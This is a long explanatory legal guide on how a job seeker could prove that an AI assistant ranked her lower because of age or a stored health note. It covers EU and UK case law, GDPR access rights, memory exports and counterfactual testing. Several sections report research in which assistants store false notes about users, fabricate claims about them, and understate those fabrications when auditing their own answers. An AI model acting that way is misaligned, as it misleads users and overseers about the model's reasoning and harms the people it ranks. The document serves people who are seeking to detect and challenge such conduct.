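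OpenAI relied on the same logs in its reply of November 2025. It said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had reported suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used it, and that he had broken its terms of use. OpenAI denied causing his death. A complete log can establish what messages a system sent someone and when, but not what the person would have done without the system. Both sides can also quote from it selectively.

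The contract claim would be more useful to Ana than the injury claims. She lost income, and in most states people can't recover purely financial losses through negligence or product liability without injury to a person or property. If her platform promised to keep coaching conversations private and then used one in recruiters' searches, she could sue over the broken promise. She should save the terms of service as they stood in March, since they may contain the promise. They may also cap her damages or require her to take the dispute to a private arbitrator.

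## When does the burden of proof move to the company in Europe?

If Ana lived in the European Union or Britain, she would first have to establish facts that suggest discrimination. She would then win unless the platform proved that it did not discriminate. In an American court, she would still have to persuade the judge or jury that the platform's stated reason was a pretext.

The rule comes from the EU's equality directives, which each member state must write into its own law. One directive covers age and disability, but only at work. Others cover race and sex at work and in the sale of goods and services. Ana, who is 52, can therefore rely on EU law if a job platform discriminates against her because of her age. If a bank refuses her a loan for the same reason, she is protected only if her country's own law goes further than the directives.

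Britain kept the rule when it left the EU. Section 136 of the Equality Act 2010 applies when there are facts from which a court could decide, "in the absence of any other explanation", that a company discriminated. The court must then find against the company unless the company shows that it did not discriminate.

Repeated rejections may not be enough to move the burden of proof. In *Royal Mail Group v Efobi* (2021), a postman born in Nigeria had applied for more than 30 other jobs at Royal Mail without success, and the company did not call as witnesses the managers who had rejected him. He still lost in the Supreme Court, which held that he had to prove, on the balance of probabilities, facts that suggested discrimination. The tribunal knew too little about the successful applicants to compare him with them. Mobley's hundred rejections helped him more in California because his case was at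 an earlier stage, where the judge assumed his allegations were true.

### What the claimant can leave out

Ana would not have to prove intent, the requirement that defeated Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination. *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (Sargeant and Magnusson, 2025) criticises computer scientists for carrying American assumptions into other legal systems. One such assumption is that removing the protected characteristic from the data avoids direct discrimination. British and EU courts also find direct discrimination when a decision depends on something inseparable from the characteristic, as pregnancy is from sex.

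A company can justify indirect discrimination by showing that its practice is a necessary and proportionate way to pursue a legitimate aim. It usually cannot justify direct discrimination this way. The main exception is age, where an employer may justify even openly treating older people worse. Ana's claim about arthritis would therefore be stronger than her claim about age if the arthritis is serious enough to count as a disability.

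She can also use a hypothetical comparator, which helps because no real 35-year-old has had her two years of conversations with the assistant. But the EU's Court of Justice has sometimes required a "specific concrete comparison", as it did in *Jyske Finans* (2017), where a lender asked a car buyer born outside the EU for extra identification. The Court also held that country of birth does not by itself show ethnic origin. A company whose model gives people lower scores because of their birthplace could cite that ruling.

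### Four kinds of initial evidence

*Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2020) reviews EU case law and identifies four kinds of evidence that can each establish a prima facie case: statistics, common-sense assessment, situation testing and inference from circumstances.

Statistics can show that a practice disadvantages a group, but the Court has never set a threshold like the American four-fifths guideline, and instead uses phrases such as "considerably more" and "far more". It once accepted a case in which 80% of the people affected were women, while an adviser to the Court thought that 60% would probably be too low. Such percentages can mislead, because if a workforce is 80% female, a rule that affects everyone in it will also affect mostly women.

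In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the Court therefore recommended comparing the proportion of each sex that can meet a condition. The case concerned a British rule that workers needed two years in a job before they could claim unfair dismissal. About 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met it, and the Court did not think the difference looked considerable. The impression depends on whether one compares those who met the condition or those who failed it:

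$$\frac{68.9}{77.4} \approx 0.89 \qquad\qquad \frac{100-68.9}{100-77.4} = \frac{31.1}{22.6} \approx 1.38$$

Women were 11% less likely than men to qualify, but 38% more likely to be excluded. Ana's lawyer would present the 38% figure, and the platform's lawyer would present the 11% figure.

The figures must also cover the right population. Wachter and colleagues recount that the Court rejected statistics about part-time workers in Berlin because the disputed rule applied throughout Germany. With an adaptive system, the equivalent dispute would be about the period the figures cover. If Ana's figures run from January to June, the platform can object that they mix two systems, the one before the March update and the one after it.

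British law helps people who face an opaque system because they don't have to explain why a disparity exists. Home Office staff had to pass a skills test before they could seek promotion. Ethnic minority candidates passed at 40.3% of the rate of white candidates, and nobody could say why. The Supreme Court held in *Essop v Home Office* (2017) that the claimants did not need to know the reason. The employer could still defend itself by justifying the test, or by showing that a particular candidate had failed for an unrelated reason, such as not finishing the test.

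Common-sense assessment needs no figures. In *Schnorbus* (2000), the Court considered a German rule that favoured applicants who had done military service. Only men had to serve, so the disadvantage to women was obvious. A ban on beards at work would just as obviously disadvantage Sikhs. Common sense would help Ana if the assistant marked down anyone who mentioned joint pain, but machine learning systems often rely on correlations that nobody would guess. Grozdanovski, a legal scholar at the University of Liège, mentions a study of Facebook data in which liking Britney Spears was "moderately indicative of homosexuality". A judge would be unlikely to presume discrimination just because a company's software took account of someone's taste in music.

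Situation testing compares how an organisation treats people who differ in one characteristic, and sock-puppet audits apply the same idea to software. The status of situation testing in court is uncertain. Wachter and colleagues point to *Kratzer* (2016), in which the Court held that the directives do not protect someone who applies for a job only to claim compensation for discrimination. This is a problem for testers who want compensation for themselves, but less of one for Ana, who wanted the work and would offer the tests as evidence of how the platform treats people like her.

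The fourth kind, inference from circumstances, includes what a company says or refuses to say. In *Feryn* (2008), a Belgian employer had said publicly that it would not hire immigrants. The Court treated the statement as discrimination, although no rejected applicant had come forward. If Ana could obtain a hidden instruction for an assistant to favour "recent graduates", it would be similar evidence.

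### Danfoss: when secrecy counts against the employer

The best precedent for a claim against an opaque system is a 1989 case about pay at the Danish manufacturer Danfoss. The company paid the same basic wage to everyone in a grade and added individual supplements for "mobility", training and length of service. Employees could not see how these criteria had affected their own pay. A union sued on behalf of two women and showed, using the pay of 157 workers, that men in the women's grades earned 6.85% more on average than women did.

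The Court of Justice ruled that the women did not have to identify the cause. If a pay system is "totally lacking in transparency" and a woman shows that women earn less than men on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate. Requiring more would have left the women without effective protection, because only the employer knew how it had set the supplements. *Judgment of the Court of 17 October 1989*, a case summary from the Czech Government Office (Úřad vlády ČR), notes that the Court drew on an earlier ruling against an opaque recruitment system, so the reasoning isn't confined to pay.

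The Court also considered two meanings of "mobility". If it meant willingness to work at different times and places, Danfoss could justify it by showing that the job required it. If it meant the quality of someone's work, Danfoss could not justify a result that consistently favoured men, because the Court found it inconceivable that women's work would generally be worse. A hiring platform that defends a lopsided ranking by saying the score measures "quality of match" could face the same objection.

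Under *Danfoss*, Ana would not have to explain how the assistant works, but she would still need to show how often, on average, the platform recommends bookkeepers over 50 and how often it recommends younger ones. The union in *Danfoss* could collect wage data from its members, but Ana doesn't have the platform's figures. The platform might also argue that its system does not totally lack transparency, since it publishes a list of ranking factors. The ruling does not settle how much disclosure is enough. But if Ana cannot tell from the list which factor hurt her, she is in much the same position as the women at Danfoss, and a court that followed the ruling's reasoning would still shift the burden.

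### Meister: when a refusal to answer counts

Galina Meister, a Russian-born engineer in her forties, applied twice for a software developer job at the German company Speech Design. The company turned her down both times without interviewing her or giving a reason. She sued for discrimination based on sex, age and ethnic origin, and asked for the file of the person it had hired.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-415/10 Galina Meister v Speech Design Carrier Systems GmbH* (2012), a press release on the ruling, reports that EU law gave Meister no right to find out whether the company had hired someone else. But a national court could take the company's refusal to give her any information into account when deciding whether to presume discrimination. It could also consider that the company had not interviewed her even though it did not dispute her expertise. The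 Court of Justice had taken a similar position a year earlier in *Kelly*, a case about a man whom an Irish university had rejected for a master's course.

A company's refusal to disclose information may be only weak evidence of discrimination. After Meister's case returned to Germany, the Federal Labour Court dismissed her claim in 2013 and held that the company's silence did not create a presumption of discrimination in her circumstances.

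Ana should still write to the platform and ask why the recommendations stopped. If it ignores her, she can present that to the court as one more fact. A platform with a good lawyer will probably send a general description of its ranking system to avoid being accused of refusing all access. It may also say truthfully that it no longer has the February version, or that only the developer knows how the model works. *Meister* concerned a company that could have answered and chose not to. The ruling leaves open what a court should infer when a company has arranged its business so that it cannot answer.

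### What happened in cases about algorithms

A Dutch student's complaint came close to testing the whole rule. Robin Pocornie, who is Black, was a master's student at VU Amsterdam during the pandemic, when the university used Proctorio, anti-cheating software that detects students' faces through a webcam. It sometimes failed to detect hers and showed messages such as "face not found" and "room too dark", according to Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software could be racist, says human rights institute* (2022). The university blamed an unstable internet connection. With help from the Racism and Technology Center, Pocornie complained to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which gives opinions on discrimination.

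In December 2022 the Institute decided that Pocornie had established a presumption of discrimination. PONT Data&Privacy published the Institute's announcement as *First time presumption of algorithmic discrimination successfully substantiated* (2022). Pocornie had no access to Proctorio's code or to other students' records. Her evidence was her undisputed trouble logging in and research showing that face detection generally works less well on darker skin. Erasmus Magazine reported that the university relied on an external investigation that Proctorio had not published, and that the university gave no figures for other students' average login times. The Institute gave the university ten weeks to prove that the software had not discriminated.

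The university succeeded. On 17 October 2023 the Institute concluded that Pocornie had had no more trouble than other students and that her skin colour had not caused the problems, according to Times Higher Education's *University's use of online proctor in exams 'not discriminatory'* (2023). The Institute did find that the university had discriminated in its slow handling of her complaint, and the university apologised, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software did not discriminate against VU student after all* (2023).

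The digital rights group Bits of Freedom, in its *Monthly update on human rights & tech* (2023), took the outcome as a sign of how hard algorithmic discrimination is to prove. The case also shows that the presumption worked as intended. General research on face detection was enough to make the university answer the claim, but could not establish what had happened during one student's exams. The university had to make that comparison, and the result went against her. A claimant who wins a presumption this way should expect the company to respond with detailed records, and should have an expert ready to check them.

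The Institute's opinions are not binding, but more than three-quarters of its findings of discrimination lead to some corrective measure, according to a government letter published by the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2025).

Italian unions won a clearer victory over the delivery company Deliveroo. Its booking system scored riders on reliability and on participation in busy periods, and let those with higher scores choose shifts first. Riders lost points for cancelling late or failing to appear. *Why the algorithmic recruiter discriminates* (Carter, 2024) reports that the Bologna labour court objected because the system ignored why a rider had stayed away. Someone who was ill, caring for a child or on strike lost points just as someone who had overslept did.

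On 31 December 2020 the court found indirect discrimination and ordered Deliveroo to pay the unions €50,000. It noted that Deliveroo made allowances for some absences, such as those caused by its own technical faults, so the company could have considered riders' reasons but chose not to. Deliveroo had also failed to explain exactly how it calculated the scores.

Two features of the case would help someone in Ana's position. The unions did not have to find a particular rider who had lost a shift, because under EU law it is enough that a practice would put a protected group at a disadvantage. The court also decided the case even though Deliveroo had stopped using the booking system before the ruling. But the riders knew the basic rule that had cost them points, and the court could work out its effect by reasoning, whereas nobody has told Ana what the assistant counts against her.

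In 2018, Finland's discrimination tribunal ruled on the case of a man whom a lender had refused credit for an online purchase. The tribunal could see the lender's scoring rules, which gave points for sex, first language, age and place of residence. The man would have qualified if he had been a woman, or if his first language had been Swedish instead of Finnish. The tribunal found discrimination and prohibited the practice, backing the ban with a conditional fine of €100,000. Anyone who saw the lender's simple table of points could work out how a different sex or first language would have changed the result, but a language model has no such table, so an outsider would need a counterfactual test.

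### Does opacity stop claimants before they begin?

Grozdanovski argues that the directives assume people can tell when they have been treated worse than others. In the Court's leading cases, the claimants all knew about the disadvantage, and the parties disputed its cause or legality. AI can hide the disadvantage itself. Suppose a bank's model favours people from certain neighbourhoods, which happen to be mostly white. Even if a rejected applicant saw the list of approved loans, she might not think to compare applicants by ethnic background.

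Carter argues that the claimant's difficulty depends on the type of claim. In direct discrimination, claimants can't make a prima facie case because the opacity of machine learning prevents them from connecting the decision to a protected characteristic. In indirect discrimination, the main difficulty comes later, when the company justifies the system with technical evidence that the claimant can't challenge.

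Courts can ask for less evidence at the start. Pocornie reached the second stage with one undisputed problem and some published research, and *Danfoss* allows a court to hold secrecy against the party that benefits from it. This helps people who already suspect a problem, but not an applicant who never learns that software ranked her. Pocornie had seen error messages, and most rejected job seekers get no such clue. Rights of access and explanation may supply some of the missing information before a lawsuit.

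*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to show direct discrimination without examining anyone's motive. A proxy is a feature that stands in for another, as a postcode can for ethnicity. The claimant must show that the model contains a criterion inextricably linked to the protected characteristic (proxy capacity) and that the model applied this criterion to her disadvantage (proxy use). For example, a photograph reveals skin colour, but a face recognition system may or may not use that information.

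In Ana's case, the stored note about arthritis is evidence of capacity, and a counterfactual test could provide evidence of use. But a reliable test requires the version of the system that made the original decision, so she would still need the company's cooperation or a court order.

### Product liability: stronger tools for injuries

EU law gives people injured by a product more help with evidence. The revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) lets individuals claim compensation from the manufacturer of a defective product without proving carelessness. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

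The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the owner uses it only for work, and loss or corruption of data that the owner does not use for work. According to its preamble, discrimination, invasion of privacy and purely financial loss do not by themselves create liability. So Ana could not use the directive to recover lost income, but a European family in the position of the Raines or Megan Garcia could use it to claim for a child's death.

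Such a family could ask the court to order disclosure once it had presented enough facts and evidence to make its claim plausible. The judge must protect trade secrets and limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, but can require the company to present technical evidence in a form that people can understand. The company can ask for disclosure too, so the family should expect to hand over the whole chat history, including the parts that hurt its case.

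The claimant must normally prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. The court must presume a defect in any of these situations:

- the company fails to disclose the evidence it was supposed to disclose;
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm;
- an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.

If the product is defective and the damage is of a kind that typically results from such a defect, the court must also presume causation. If technical complexity still makes the proof excessively difficult after disclosure, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company may rebut any of these presumptions. In a suicide case, it would probably point to the person's earlier history, as OpenAI did in California.

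Under the directive, a court judging whether a product is defective also considers the product's ability to keep learning after release. If a defect came from an update under the manufacturer's control, the manufacturer can't escape liability by showing that the defect appeared after release.

The new rules apply only to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Chatbots released earlier stay under the old law, but the preamble treats a substantial modification as a new release, whether it comes from an update or continuous learning. The date and size of an update could therefore determine which law applies to a death or injury.

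Member states have until the same day to put the directive into national law. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, lists the measures each state has reported. A claimant should check her country's entry before relying on the new rules. If her government is late, she cannot invoke the directive directly against a private company. She can still ask the court to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible, and she may be able to claim compensation from the state for her loss.

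A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive of September 2022, would have come closer to helping Ana. It covered fault-based claims for damages, which can include losses from discrimination. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, which include most recruitment software. If a company disobeyed, the court would have presumed that the company had breached its duty of care.

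The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. Grozdanovski also cites criticism that the rules were unclear. Under the proposal, Ana's platform would have faced a court order backed by a presumption. Under the equality directives, the platform risks only that a judge may hold its silence against it, a possibility that did not help Meister.

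## What can a person collect and demand about their own treatment?

On the day Ana notices that employers have stopped writing, she should copy everything her account will show her, because each new chat can change what the assistant stores. She should save:

- her conversations with the assistant in full, including her own messages, since an answer means little without its question;
- the date, time and time zone of each conversation;
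- her account settings, especially whether memory was on and any standing instructions she had entered;
- the model name, if the platform displays one;
- every saved memory, the summary of what the assistant remembers, and any list of sources under its answers;
- employers' messages from before and after March, and the platform's announcement of the update;
- a full export of her data, which the company may need several days to prepare.

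She should do all this before she questions the assistant about what happened. If she repeatedly asks whether it rates older people lower, it may store a note that she suspects discrimination, and that note will be mixed in with the earlier memories in her export.

Deleting the note that says Ana has arthritis could destroy evidence, though she will want it gone because it may still be losing her work. Correcting it to "mother has arthritis" may also remove the proof that it was wrong. Under Article 18 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), she can instead require the platform to keep the note but stop using it, if she disputes its accuracy or if the platform had no right to use it. She can also make the platform keep data that it no longer needs but that she needs for a legal claim.

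No general American law gives her that option, so she should save her copies, ask the platform in writing to preserve its own, and only then correct the note. Once she expects to sue, she also has a duty to preserve evidence. If she deletes chats to keep them from the other side, the judge can tell jurors to presume the chats would have hurt her case, or even dismiss the case.

### Proving that a chat is genuine

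To authenticate the chat in US federal court under Federal Rule of Evidence 901, Ana needs only enough evidence for a reasonable juror to find that it is what she says it is. Her own testimony that she had the conversation and took the screenshots can meet this standard. But anyone can edit the text of a web page in a browser before taking a screenshot, and the platform may suggest that she did. An export is harder to dispute because the platform produced the file and can compare it with its own records.

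An expert can also calculate a hash of the export, a short code that almost certainly changes if anyone alters a single character. Rule 902 then lets the expert certify the copy in writing instead of testifying. The hash can only reveal changes made after the expert calculates it, so Ana should have this done early.

Proving that a chat is genuine does not prove that what the assistant wrote in it was true.

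### What memory files contain

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined the memory files of ChatGPT users. Eighty people used the GDPR's right of access to obtain their chat histories, then donated them to the researchers. The histories contained 2,050 memory entries, each linked to the message that had triggered it. Such a link would show Ana when the platform recorded her arthritis and from which words.

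ChatGPT had created 96% of the entries without a request from the user. The researchers counted an entry as requested only if the user's message contained a word such as "remember" or "store", so they may have missed requests worded differently. About 52% of the entries held psychological information, such as a user's goals, fears or beliefs. About 7% held data that the GDPR specially protects, most often about health, and 35% of the participants had health information in memory. OpenAI's policy was not to store such details unless the user asked. A policy against storing health information therefore doesn't prove that a platform never recorded Ana's arthritis. These shares are approximate, because a language model classified the entries and agreed with human annotators on personal data only 74% of the time.

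The study also describes 84% of the memories as directly grounded in what users had said. This figure comes from matching words without testing their meaning, so a note that the user "has arthritis" would count as grounded even if the user had written "My mother has arthritis". The researchers also had a model judge whether each entry followed from the user's history. It rated 77% of the entries as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. One user had asked for "bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT stored that the user likes Nirvana. Some ratings were too low because the judging model had no access to files that users had uploaded. Still, false notes are common enough that Ana should check hers against the original message.

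### What an export leaves out

The exports in the study included messages, replies, timestamps, the model used for each reply and memory updates. None of this would show Ana the hidden instructions, the temperature setting or the recruiters' searches. The model's name identifies only one part of the version.

A complete list of memories also doesn't show which of them affected a particular result. *MEMAUDIT* (Ma, Zhou et al., 2026) tested five memory systems on 50 simulated users, each with 31 hidden facts that could come up while the assistant helped with ordinary tasks. It then tried to reconstruct those facts, once from everything the system had stored and once from the five items that the system's own search returned for a relevant query. Reconstruction scored about 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 with the whole store and lower with the search results, so the searches missed some relevant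 information that the systems had stored. To connect the arthritis note to a shortlist, Ana needs a record of what the system retrieved for that recruiter's search.

Newer memory systems may make the source of an entry harder to find. In the donated histories, one message triggered each entry. When a background process condenses many chats into a summary, as ChatGPT's now does, a statement in that summary may not come from any single message.

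### Why the assistant's own explanation is weak evidence

Ana could ask the assistant why it stopped recommending her. It would probably give a fluent answer, but unless the platform has given it a log, it has no record of how it made the shortlist. It would generate a plausible reason from the information it has about her now, possibly using a different model version from the one it used then.

Models also often invent things about their users. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented people and set them six tasks, such as writing a letter of recommendation or choosing a birthday gift. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, classified each of the 143,616 claims the models made about these people. It agreed with a human annotator 95% of the time on whether a claim went beyond the evidence. Depending on the model, 35% to 49%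 of the claims were stereotypes or fabrications. The tasks partly explain these high rates, since one of them was to describe the person's apartment, which nobody could do without making things up. But the rate was still 27% on the most concrete task.

The researchers also had each model audit its own answers. Qwen3-8B classified 13% of its claims as unsupported, while the judge classified 49% as unsupported. For GPT-4o-mini, the figures were 20% and 45%. Across the 12 models, those that reported fewer unsupported claims tended to make more of them (rank correlation −0.60), but with so few models this pattern is uncertain, with a plausible range of −0.90 to +0.06. Still, given one supported and one unsupported claim from the same model, that model's audit would rank them correctly 58% to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

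So if the assistant told Ana that it had ranked her lower because of her arthritis, the platform could plausibly reply that the model had made this up. If the assistant denied it, the denial would be equally weak evidence. The assistant's answers are better evidence of what information it can retrieve than of why it ranked her lower. If Ana opens a new chat and asks what information it has about her health, without mentioning arthritis, and the assistant names arthritis, then it almost certainly had access to that information.

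### The European right to a copy

Article 15 of the GDPR entitles Ana to a free copy of the personal data that the platform holds about her. She can also ask where the data came from, who received it and how long the platform will keep it. The platform has one month to answer, or three if the request is complex. Britain has kept this right, but companies there only have to make a reasonable and proportionate search.

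The right covers what a company concludes about a person as well as what she told it. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's exam paper were the candidate's personal data. Ana can therefore ask for her inferred age, any inferred health conditions and her scores. Most usefully, she could request a list of every recruiter's search since January in which the system considered her, with her score and whether the system displayed her profile. The list would show the worse treatment she can now only infer from silence. She will not get the profiles of the candidates who beat her, because the platform must protect their data too. Article 15 also does not help if the platform never recorded the searches or has already deleted them.

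She does not have to explain why she wants the data. In *FT v DW* (2023), a German patient who suspected malpractice asked his dentist for his records. The Court held that he was entitled to a free first copy even though his purpose was unrelated to data protection.

Drivers have used access rights to challenge automated management. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola to disclose more about how their systems assessed drivers. The court rejected the companies' argument that the drivers were abusing the right of access. It also found that Uber's staff had played little more than a symbolic part in some decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts.

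### What an explanation must contain

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions by a company that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make these decisions if a contract requires it, a law allows it or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand a human review and contest the result. Article 15 also entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in these automated decisions.

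In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. Ana's platform would probably say that recruiters make the decisions, but she has a good argument by analogy with *SCHUFA*. A recruiter who sees ten names chooses only among those ten, so no human made any choice about Ana, whose name never appeared.

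In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025, the Court set out what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, clear enough to show which personal data the assessor had used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The assessor could satisfy the requirement by explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the assessor claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or the court, which decides what the customer may see.

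This ruling suggests that Ana should ask whether the system would have recommended her for the same search without the arthritis note, and whether it would have done so if her graduation year were 15 years later. She should also ask for the procedure that the platform used on each date, because an account of the June version would not explain what happened in March.

### Does Article 86 of the AI Act apply yet?

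Article 86 of the EU's AI Act could help Ana if the platform shows that a human made the final decision. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 86* reproduces the text, which covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk systems, including most recruitment software. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect on Ana, and she must consider it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Grozdanovski argues that claimants may find Article 86 easier to use than Article 22 of the GDPR, but that neither guarantees disclosure.

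Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. The amending regulation on EUR-Lex postponed three sections of Chapter III, which contain the main high-risk rules, until December 2027 for systems like Ana's. It did not change Article 86, which is under remedies in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*.

A company can still give two reasons for refusing. The first is that the article that determines which systems are high-risk has been postponed, so no system legally counts as high-risk yet. Ana could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the systems "listed in Annex III". The second, which is harder to answer, is that under the amended Article 111, the Act covers operators of high-risk systems already on the market only if the design changes significantly after the high-risk rules take effect. That limit appears to apply to the whole Act, including Article 86. If the developer keeps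 redesigning the assistant, the company would probably lose this exemption after 2027, too late for a decision made in March 2026. Ana can cite Article 86 in her letter, but should base her request on the GDPR.

### Pending changes to access rights

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of proposals from November 2025, would make the GDPR less useful to someone preparing a lawsuit. According to the digital rights network EDRi (2026), companies could refuse, delay or charge for access requests that they consider abusive or that serve any purpose other than data protection. Companies could easily object to Ana's request, since she wants evidence of discrimination. The proposal would also let companies treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could make it.

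An early draft from the Council, which represents the member states, seemed to drop the proposed rewrite of Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the European Parliament should settle its own position in February. The two institutions can negotiate a final text only after that, so Ana can still rely on the existing rules if she asks now.

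### What Americans can demand

American law gives people a right to know the reasons for a decision in particular markets. If a bank refused Ana a loan, it would have to give her its specific principal reasons or tell her that she could ask for them. Under Regulation B, the bank cannot simply say that she failed to reach a qualifying score. But the official commentary on the regulation suggests that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, so a lender whose model uses hundreds of inputs will leave most of those inputs out.

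The law covers hiring only in part. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, an employer that plans to reject an applicant because of a consumer report, such as a background check, must first give her a copy. She can then dispute errors in it. It is unclear whether an AI system's rating of a candidate counts as a consumer report. In January 2026, two job applicants sued the hiring software company Eightfold AI, arguing that its ratings do. If courts accept the argument, people in Ana's position could see and correct a false note before an employer rejected them because of it.

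California gives people broader rights. Its privacy law lets residents, including job applicants, request the personal information that a larger business holds about them. In 2022 the state's Attorney General concluded that this includes inferences the business has drawn. Other states' privacy laws usually exclude job applicants.

From 1 January 2027, businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions, including hiring, must also explain those decisions to Californians who ask. They must say why they used the technology, how its logic produced an output about that person, and how they used the output. The rules apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Human involvement counts only if someone knows how to interpret the output, reviews it with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A business therefore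 cannot avoid the rules by having an employee approve whatever the software proposes.

The rules may still not help Ana. It is unclear whether they cover a decision made in March 2026, before businesses had to comply. Businesses can also withhold trade secrets. If a business ignores her request, she can complain to the state's privacy agency or the Attorney General, but she cannot sue over the refusal under the privacy law. Colorado has a different requirement, to disclose the system's version on request, which would help with an adaptive system.

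### Can Ana check the explanation she receives?

Suppose the platform replies that it stopped recommending Ana because she wants a commute of less than ten miles. Erwan Le Merrer and Gilles Trédan proved in *Remote explainability faces the bouncer problem* (2020) that a single user cannot verify such an explanation from outside. They compare a company that gives a false explanation to a nightclub bouncer who turns a man away for a discriminatory reason but tells him it was because of his shoes.

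The proof is short. Let $\ell$ stand for the lawful facts about a person, such as experience and preferred commute, and $d$ for a protected characteristic such as age. The company's real rule is $f(\ell, d)$, but it claims to use a rule $g(\ell)$ that ignores age. To deceive Ana, it needs only a rule that gives the right result in her case:

$$g(\ell_{\text{Ana}}) = f(\ell_{\text{Ana}}, d_{\text{Ana}})$$

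Some rule will always fit one person's result. "Leave out everyone who wants a commute under ten miles" fits Ana's result, even if the system left her out because she is 52. The company could invent a different rule for the next person who asks. It might not intend to mislead anyone, because an explanation tool can produce a rule that fits the result but played no part in it.

Comparing explanations makes deception harder. Suppose Ben, who is 35, has the same lawful facts as Ana, and the system recommended him for the same search. Then $\ell_{\text{Ben}} = \ell_{\text{Ana}}$, and $g$ would have to give the same answer for both. No such rule can explain their different results, so something other than those facts must have affected them. Ben and Ana need not match exactly. If Ben wants a commute of under five miles and still got recommended, the explanation Ana received is false or at least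 incomplete.

The contradiction would not prove that the platform used her age. The system might have used a different model version, a random choice, or another fact that the platform left out of its explanation. Le Merrer and Trédan also showed that, in practical settings, comparing several explanations is unlikely to reveal a contradiction. Users improve their odds if they collect many explanations of similar decisions from the same week, before an update changes the system. They can also press for specific answers such as "your commute limit is under ten miles", which Ben's result contradicts, because no result can contradict "we consider a range of factors".

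## Would the system have treated a different person better?

Ana would not need to compare herself with Ben if she could compare herself with a copy of herself that differs in one fact. A substitution test creates this copy by changing a single piece of information, such as the stored note about her arthritis, and leaving the rest of her record alone. Counterfactual fairness also changes everything in her record that the arthritis caused, so a system can pass one test and fail the other.

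### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision fair to someone if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. Their formula is

$$P\big(\hat{Y}_{A\leftarrow a}(U)=y \mid X=x, A=a\big) = P\big(\hat{Y}_{A\leftarrow a'}(U)=y \mid X=x, A=a\big)$$

$A$ is the protected characteristic. Ana's actual value is $a$, having arthritis, and $a'$ is the alternative, not having it. $X$ stands for the other facts on record, such as her work history, and $x$ for their values in her case. $U$ stands for unrecorded background causes that the characteristic does not affect, such as how much she enjoys bookkeeping. $\hat{Y}$ is the system's output, and $y$ is one possible output, such as "recommend". The arrow in $A\leftarrow a'$ means setting the characteristic to $a'$ and letting everything that depends on it change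 too. The part after the vertical bar is the same on both sides because both probabilities concern Ana as she actually is. The equation must hold for every output $y$ and every alternative $a'$.

Suppose Ana became a bookkeeper 20 years ago, and arthritis forced her to take a break that ended six years ago. The system recommends only people with at least ten years of unbroken work. The calculation takes three steps:

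1. Infer the background from the record. Ana has arthritis and six unbroken years, and we assume that without the illness she would have worked throughout.
2. Set arthritis to "no".
3. Recalculate the record, which now has 20 unbroken years, and run the system on it.

The system rejects the real Ana and recommends the recalculated one, so it is not counterfactually fair. A substitution test would miss this, because deleting the note leaves the six years unchanged.

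A company can't prove that its system is fair just by leaving out a protected characteristic such as race. Kusner and colleagues give the example of an insurer that charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers like them. If people of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else, the insurer overcharges them even though it doesn't record race.

In Ana's case, if the system reacts to the note itself, that looks like disparate treatment. The rule about unbroken work looks neutral, but American disability law lets her challenge it if it screened her out because of a disability. She would use the three-step calculation to argue that it did.

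The assumption in the first step is the weak point, because the platform could reply that Ana would have taken the break anyway to care for her mother. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that anyone using the definition must first choose which alternative worlds to consider and what makes one close to the real world. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) defends the approach because it makes such assumptions explicit. A judge could then ask Ana for evidence, such as a doctor's letter from the time of the break.

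### Testing the arthritis note

A substitution test doesn't require a theory of how Ana's life would have gone. Suppose the platform gives a copy of its system her CV, a recruiter's request for ten bookkeepers and a fixed pool of other candidates, and keeps the hidden instructions, model version and temperature the same. It then runs the search with and without the arthritis note in the system's memory of her, enough times to rule out chance.

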